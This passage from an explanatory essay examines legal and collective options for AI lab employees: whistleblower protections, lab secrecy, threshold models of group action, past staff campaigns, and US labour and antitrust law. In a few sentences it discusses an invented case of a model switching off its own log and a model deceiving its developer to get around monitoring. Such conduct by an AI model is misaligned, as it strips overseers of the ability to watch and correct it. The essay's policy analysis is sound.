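| UK whistleblower law | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or likely danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer, regulators, sometimes the press |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a substantial and specific danger | The company, government |

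Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A warning that a model might help criminals steal $400 million would not meet that threshold. Late amendments also narrowed who the law covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who designs faster chips, for instance, probably isn't covered, even if she sees the same danger as a tester.

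Wang, Korbak and Balesni probably counted as safety staff. SB 53 might protect warnings they gave their managers, but its list of recipients does not include outside auditors such as METR. If they sued, they would have to show that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers who go straight to the authorities, and those who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive takes effect through each member state's national law, so it is more useful to an engineer in Paris than to one in San Francisco. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

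Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating that month. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the measure.

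A different federal bill, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, could weaken existing protection. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The bill contains its own whistleblower protections but might displace SB 53. New York's labour law is less likely to be displaced because it applies to every industry.

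### Dangerous but legal

No American law requires a lab to test a model for a set number of weeks. A tester in San Francisco who reports that her lab has cut testing from six weeks to nine days may therefore not be reporting anything illegal. Neither of California's laws clearly protects her unless she can connect the cut to a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also helps her by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises six weeks of testing, giving her nine days breaks the law, and she can report that. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, she probably has nothing to report. When a company makes its promises vaguer, its staff can therefore safely disclose less.

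The tester in the invented case, whose model switched off its own log, might be in a better position. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If her finding qualifies and the company doesn't report it, she can report that failure as a breach. But four unexplained runs out of two hundred may not show that the model was deceiving anyone.

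California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may narrow the gap. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, arguing that its poorly secured tests created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that the suit singles it out. If the court accepts Bonta's argument, an employee who reports reckless testing would be reporting a breach of the law, so California's general whistleblower law would cover her even if she does not work on safety.

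Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It would help a tester whose employer tells investors that a model passed a test it had failed, but not one whose employer openly admits to hurrying.

The pending federal act would close more of this gap. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal because an employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger without identifying a law her employer had broken. Federal employees have worked under this test for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe. According to Legal 500, the act would also make it a violation for a company to fail to respond properly to such a danger. If a manager ignored the tester's report,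 she could report that too.

### Why labs guard their secrets

Labs have good reasons to control what information leaves the company. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Free Press Journal reports the arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI a few weeks before the three dismissals. Even a well-meant warning can do harm. If the tester published exactly how her model switches off its log, criminals might learn to make other models do the same.

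The leak about Astra could have made the race more dangerous, because it suggested that a less readable model was also more powerful, which gave rivals a reason to try the same design. Jakub Pachocki called the report confused, but he worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and the fired researchers share that fear. They disagree with OpenAI about who leaked, but few people on either side would say the leak helped.

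Anthropic has promised METR's staff access like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. With a rule like this, both sides know what can't be shared. At OpenAI, by contrast, Korbak says the policies for working with METR were still changing while he did the work. His disappearing messages would have protected secrets from anyone who stole his phone, but they also kept OpenAI from checking what he had sent.

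Secrecy also lets a company hide its mistakes. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. Koch is not a neutral observer, because he helps AI whistleblowers and campaigns for stronger protection, but an accord that relies on internal controls does depend on employees who are willing to report when those controls fail.

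### Help from outside

An employee can get advice before she discloses anything. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. A tester could ask whether models from other companies are known to switch off their logs, and might learn that her finding is harmless or worse than she thought.

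She can also talk to a lawyer. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. If her lab is rushing without breaking the law, she may again be unprotected, so she might do better to describe the problem in general terms and leave the documents at work.

If the tester goes to the press instead, American law gives her very little protection. Former employees can say more, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement. After Jacob Coxon resigned, for example, he could give his opinion of the danger without revealing any of Anthropic's technical secrets. But the tester's warning depends on a particular result, which her employer will almost certainly regard as confidential.

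Psst, a nonprofit that offers legal help to people in the technology industry, runs an encrypted "digital safe" where they can leave information without making it public right away. Its lawyers can look for similar accounts from other people, so nobody has to come forward alone. If the tester and her counterpart at a rival lab both used it, a lawyer might notice that their models had the same fault.

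## What can employees do together that none can do alone?

A tester who is worried about a launch may have many colleagues who feel the same, but she can't tell from their behaviour. People who think they are the only ones worried usually keep quiet, and others take their silence for agreement. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. A public count of the people willing to act corrects the mistake and can change what a whole office does without changing anybody's opinion of AI.

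### Ten testers and one threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains group action by giving each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten testers at a frontier lab all want to refuse to approve a rushed launch, and their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Each is waiting for at least one other person to refuse, so nobody does.

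Then one of the two testers with a threshold of 1 decides she is willing to refuse first. The other joins her, followed by the tester who needed two refusals, then the one who needed three, and so on until all ten have refused. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change that would barely show up in a survey of the team.

The testers could also act together even if none of them is willing to go first. Each could tell a lawyer in confidence how many others would have to join before she would, and the lawyer would reveal the names only after finding a group large enough to satisfy everyone in it. If all ten act together, each has nine others with her, which is enough for even the most cautious. They still have to trust one another to follow through, as in an assurance game.

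| Situation | Testers who refuse |
|---|---|
| Nobody will go first | 0 |
| One tester lowers her threshold from 1 to 0 | 10 |
| Original thresholds, with sealed pledges | 10 |
| Sealed pledges, after the tester with a threshold of 4 has left | 4 |

The last row shows how fragile such a group can be. With nine testers left, each has only eight others, so the one who needs nine drops out. The one who needs eight then has only seven, so she drops out too. This continues until only the testers with thresholds of 1, 1, 2 and 3 remain. Dismissing or transferring one person can therefore end six people's objections, even if the lab didn't intend that.

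Acting together also makes employees harder to replace, so "someone else will do it" can be false of a group even when it is nearly true of each member. When the engineer in the earlier example left, the lab lost 28% of her contribution. If fifty engineers like her left one at a time, the lab would lose the work of 14. If they all left at once and the lab could find only twenty suitable people to hire, it would fill 40% of the posts and lose the work of 34.

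### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", accusing the government of making each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their differences and keep refusing these demands together, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

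The number of signatures grew quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. This growth is consistent with people waiting for others to sign first, though press coverage would also have brought in people who had not heard of the letter. Staff of rival labs also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its legal case.

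OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, and it cancelled the company's contract. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* says the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI allows autonomous "kill chains", in which software handles every step from choosing a target to attacking it. Sam Altman had said that same week that OpenAI would refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, according to Hvylya's summary of an article in The Atlantic. He was already negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

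The signatories had learned what their colleagues thought, but Altman made the decision, and they had not told him what they would do if he signed. Signing a letter carries little risk, so a thousand signatures show how many people object but not how many would stop work. OpenAI's staff were more specific in November 2023, when they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving.

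### Stopping a use and changing the pace

Technology workers have a longer record of trying to stop particular uses of AI than of trying to slow its development.

| Campaign | What staff wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Google's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone video | Google let the contract lapse |
| Google, 2024 | An end to Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |
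| Amazon, 2025 | A slower and cleaner approach to AI | Amazon increased its spending |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | A joint refusal of two military uses | OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon |

The Maven protest is the best-known success, though it restrained only Google, and only for several years. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, and around a dozen resigned. Google left the project and promised not to build AI for weapons. Project Maven continued with other suppliers, and by 2026 it was using a model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025.

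That reversal upset staff at Google DeepMind in London. By April 2025 about 300 of them were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, the Financial Times reported, and staff there later held a union vote. Unlike a petition, a union gives them a lasting organisation. British law would still limit what it could do about weapons or the speed of research. If the law compels an employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and the law protects a strike only if it is mainly about matters such as working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work.

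The Amazon letter of November 2025 was the only one of the four campaigns to object to the pace itself. Its organisers, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, condemned a "warp-speed approach to AI development". They pointed out that the company's annual emissions had grown by roughly 35% since 2019, despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040, and that it planned to spend $150 billion on new data centres. More than 1,000 employees signed. Amazon later planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, then raised the figure. It had announced 14,000 job cuts a month before the letter, so its managers had little reason to fear that office staff would walk out.

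Stopping a contract is easier than slowing AI development because one executive can cancel a contract, everyone can see whether it has been cancelled, and the company keeps the rest of its business. The pace of AI development depends on thousands of decisions about hiring, computing power and testing. A company could delay one model to satisfy its staff and make up the time on the next.

Even campaigns against a single use of a technology have mostly failed. Mazo told Tech Policy Press that technology workers who protested over social issues had mostly been ignored or faced retaliation. From 2019, many turned to forming unions and campaigning for pay transparency and the reinstatement of dismissed colleagues. That year, software engineers at HCL Technologies in Pittsburgh formed the first recognised majority union of their profession in the United States.

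No staff campaign is known to have slowed a frontier lab's development as a whole. The nearest case is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but that decision affected only one model.

Researchers may have had more effect on what their companies tell politicians. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside the labs. A Russian summary of her article, 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), reports that the researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. It adds that any deal the companies make with the Trump administration or with each other will need their leading scientists' approval. A source close to the administration complained that the researchers had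 emasculated OpenAI. People in Washington who dislike this influence have no obvious reason to invent it, but they may exaggerate it to embarrass the company.

### A coalition and a case for unions

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. According to The Irish Times, the Coalition began as an informal side project to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people who were wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to. The Coalition will add something new if it gets people to agree on what they will do when a company ignores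 an open letter.

Scott Alexander argued in November on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that lab employees should organise, though not necessarily in an official union. Two or more workers acting together can already claim some protection under American labour law. He suggests that staff who find "union" too hostile a word could call themselves a research council. Together, employees could demand that their company hire independent evaluators by a fixed date or publish how much computing power it gives to safety work, and they could strike if it refused.

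Alexander thinks an employee organisation would help even at a company where staff trust the leaders. Executives struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside the company can hold them to their word. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if staff were ready to protest when it was broken. This would matter most if the labs are in an assurance game.

Alexander's boldest idea is for staff at rival labs to make matching commitments. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order researchers to build a *looped transformer*, a design that reveals less of a model's reasoning. The researchers object, and Altman answers that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. The researchers then ask Anthropic's researchers whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, Altman's argument no longer holds for Anthropic. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek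 could still go ahead, but he hopes the industry or a government could build on the agreement.

This plan partly solves the problem of checking that a rival keeps its promise, because Anthropic's researchers would know what Anthropic was building. But they might be unable to tell anyone. A lab's choice of design is among its most valuable secrets, and even calling a strike would reveal that their company had chosen a looped transformer. The two groups would do better to agree in advance on a neutral person, such as an outside evaluator, who could confirm that neither company had broken the agreement.

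### What American labour law protects

Alexander is right that employees don't need a union to be protected. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had broken the law by firing seven non-union workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

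The Act does not cover supervisors or managers, however, which is a serious gap at AI labs. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court counted the university's professors as managers because they effectively decided what it taught and how. A senior researcher who directs a team or sets research policy may fall outside the Act for similar reasons. Labour law therefore often gives the least protection against dismissal to the people a lab would find hardest to replace.

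Employees who are covered also need a demand connected to their work. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who handed out leaflets about the minimum wage and other political questions, but it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests. Alexander thinks many safety demands would qualify, including whistleblower protection, outside audits and the staffing of safety teams. He also suggests starting with demands about AI that automates research, since it threatens researchers' own jobs. Those demands are probably the safest legally. He concedes that the danger of human extinction wouldn't count as a working condition, because extinction would harm everyone else just as much.

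American law generally protects a full strike over working conditions, but not a *partial strike*, in which employees stay at work and refuse some of their tasks. OpenAI's researchers could therefore lose their protection if they refused to build the looped transformer but continued their other work. They would also lose it if they deliberately worked slowly.

Employees who publicly criticise their company's product can lose legal protection if they don't connect the criticism to a dispute about work. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a dispute with their station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their firing for disloyalty. A tester who publicly calls her company's model dangerous would be safer if she tied her criticism to a shared complaint about work, such as having nine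 days to do six weeks of testing. She would still have to protect confidential information.

Even when a strike over pay or conditions is lawful, the employer may hire permanent replacements for the strikers. Strikers who offer to return generally have a right to suitable vacancies as they arise, so Alexander slightly overstates the risk in describing them as fired afterwards because somebody else has their jobs. Strikers have a stronger right to get their jobs back if the employer's breach of labour law caused the strike.

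A formal union could make the company negotiate over pay, hours and conditions, but usually not over the central direction of the business, such as whether to train a larger model. The union could ask for longer testing because of the hours its members work, but the company might answer that the launch date is a business decision.

Antitrust law also complicates agreements between rival labs' staff. Alexander is broadly right that deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt when it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Four years later, in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3*, it ruled against a union of New York electricians that had joined local manufacturers and contractors to shut out equipment made elsewhere.

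The exemption is therefore weakest when executives secretly want the deal. If Altman and Dario Amodei encouraged their employees to make a pact that the companies could not lawfully make themselves, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies. Alexander accepts that his example might be borderline legal, particularly if it looked like a deal between the two chief executives or had no link to working conditions. He would still welcome a court case, because he expects any penalties to be weak and thinks powerful AI may arrive before the courts decide. An engineer whose visa depends on her job would be risking more than he would.

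Alexander's main reply to all these limits is that AI researchers are too scarce to need much legal protection. A company that fired dozens of them would lose people worth tens of millions of dollars each and make national news. This is plausible for a large group, but scarcity did not protect the three safety researchers OpenAI fired. Those firings may have raised their colleagues' thresholds for speaking up.

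*As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) argues for organising beyond labour law and everyday workplace issues. Lab staff who want to slow a whole industry would have to do this anyway, because the law gives them little help with that demand.

### Who would not join?

A slowdown organised by employees faces the most common objection to any slowdown, which is that other labs and countries would continue. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He objects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. His colleagues would have a commercial reason to stay out of a pact between employees of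 the leading labs, and they might catch up if those labs stopped without them. Researchers in China could not easily join, because Chinese law does not allow independent unions.

A pact between two labs would be most useful for preventing something that only the leading labs can build, or for gaining a few months. WKAR reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development, so a staff pact would face legal opposition from the start.

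Colleagues within one lab also disagree, even those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They could probably agree on protection for whistleblowers or a minimum testing period, but a strike for a slowdown might divide them. An organisation that decides by majority vote could even oppose a slowdown.

Some established unions already oppose limits on AI's growth. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to press politicians to reject any moratorium on data centres, because building them provides so much work. A nurses' union persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over software that calculates how much care patients need, but it could not stop hospitals from using such systems altogether. Nurses work for organisations that use AI rather than build it, and their bargaining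 has won some control over how an employer uses AI but has not affected how fast the labs develop it.

Silicon Valley's office workers have mostly stayed out of unions, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) suggests that AI and immigration enforcement are giving them new reasons to join. Google employees rallied for job security in July 2026, and speakers described colleagues who had lost their visa sponsorship when they were laid off (KQED, 2026). These workers could support limits on automation to keep their jobs, and a frontier lab's safety staff could support the same limits to slow AI's improvement of itself.

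High pay complicates any alliance between employees. Brookings argues that AI researchers have less incentive than company leaders to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences, and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values. It also notes that the line between worker and owner in an AI lab is gradual. Researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars are close to being owners. They can afford to strike for a year, but a strike that lowered the company's value could cost them far more than a year's salary. Colleagues who hadn't agreed to the strike would lose money too, and might press the strikers to give up.

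Automated research could eliminate the staff's bargaining power. When the fifty engineers left together, their lab lost the work of 34 because it could not find enough replacements. If AI systems could do 90% of the engineers' work, the lab would lose the work of only five, even if it hired no one. If Alexander is right that such systems are close, lab staff who want to keep their leverage might first ask for a rule against using AI to do strikers' work, while a strike would still hurt the lab enough to win one.
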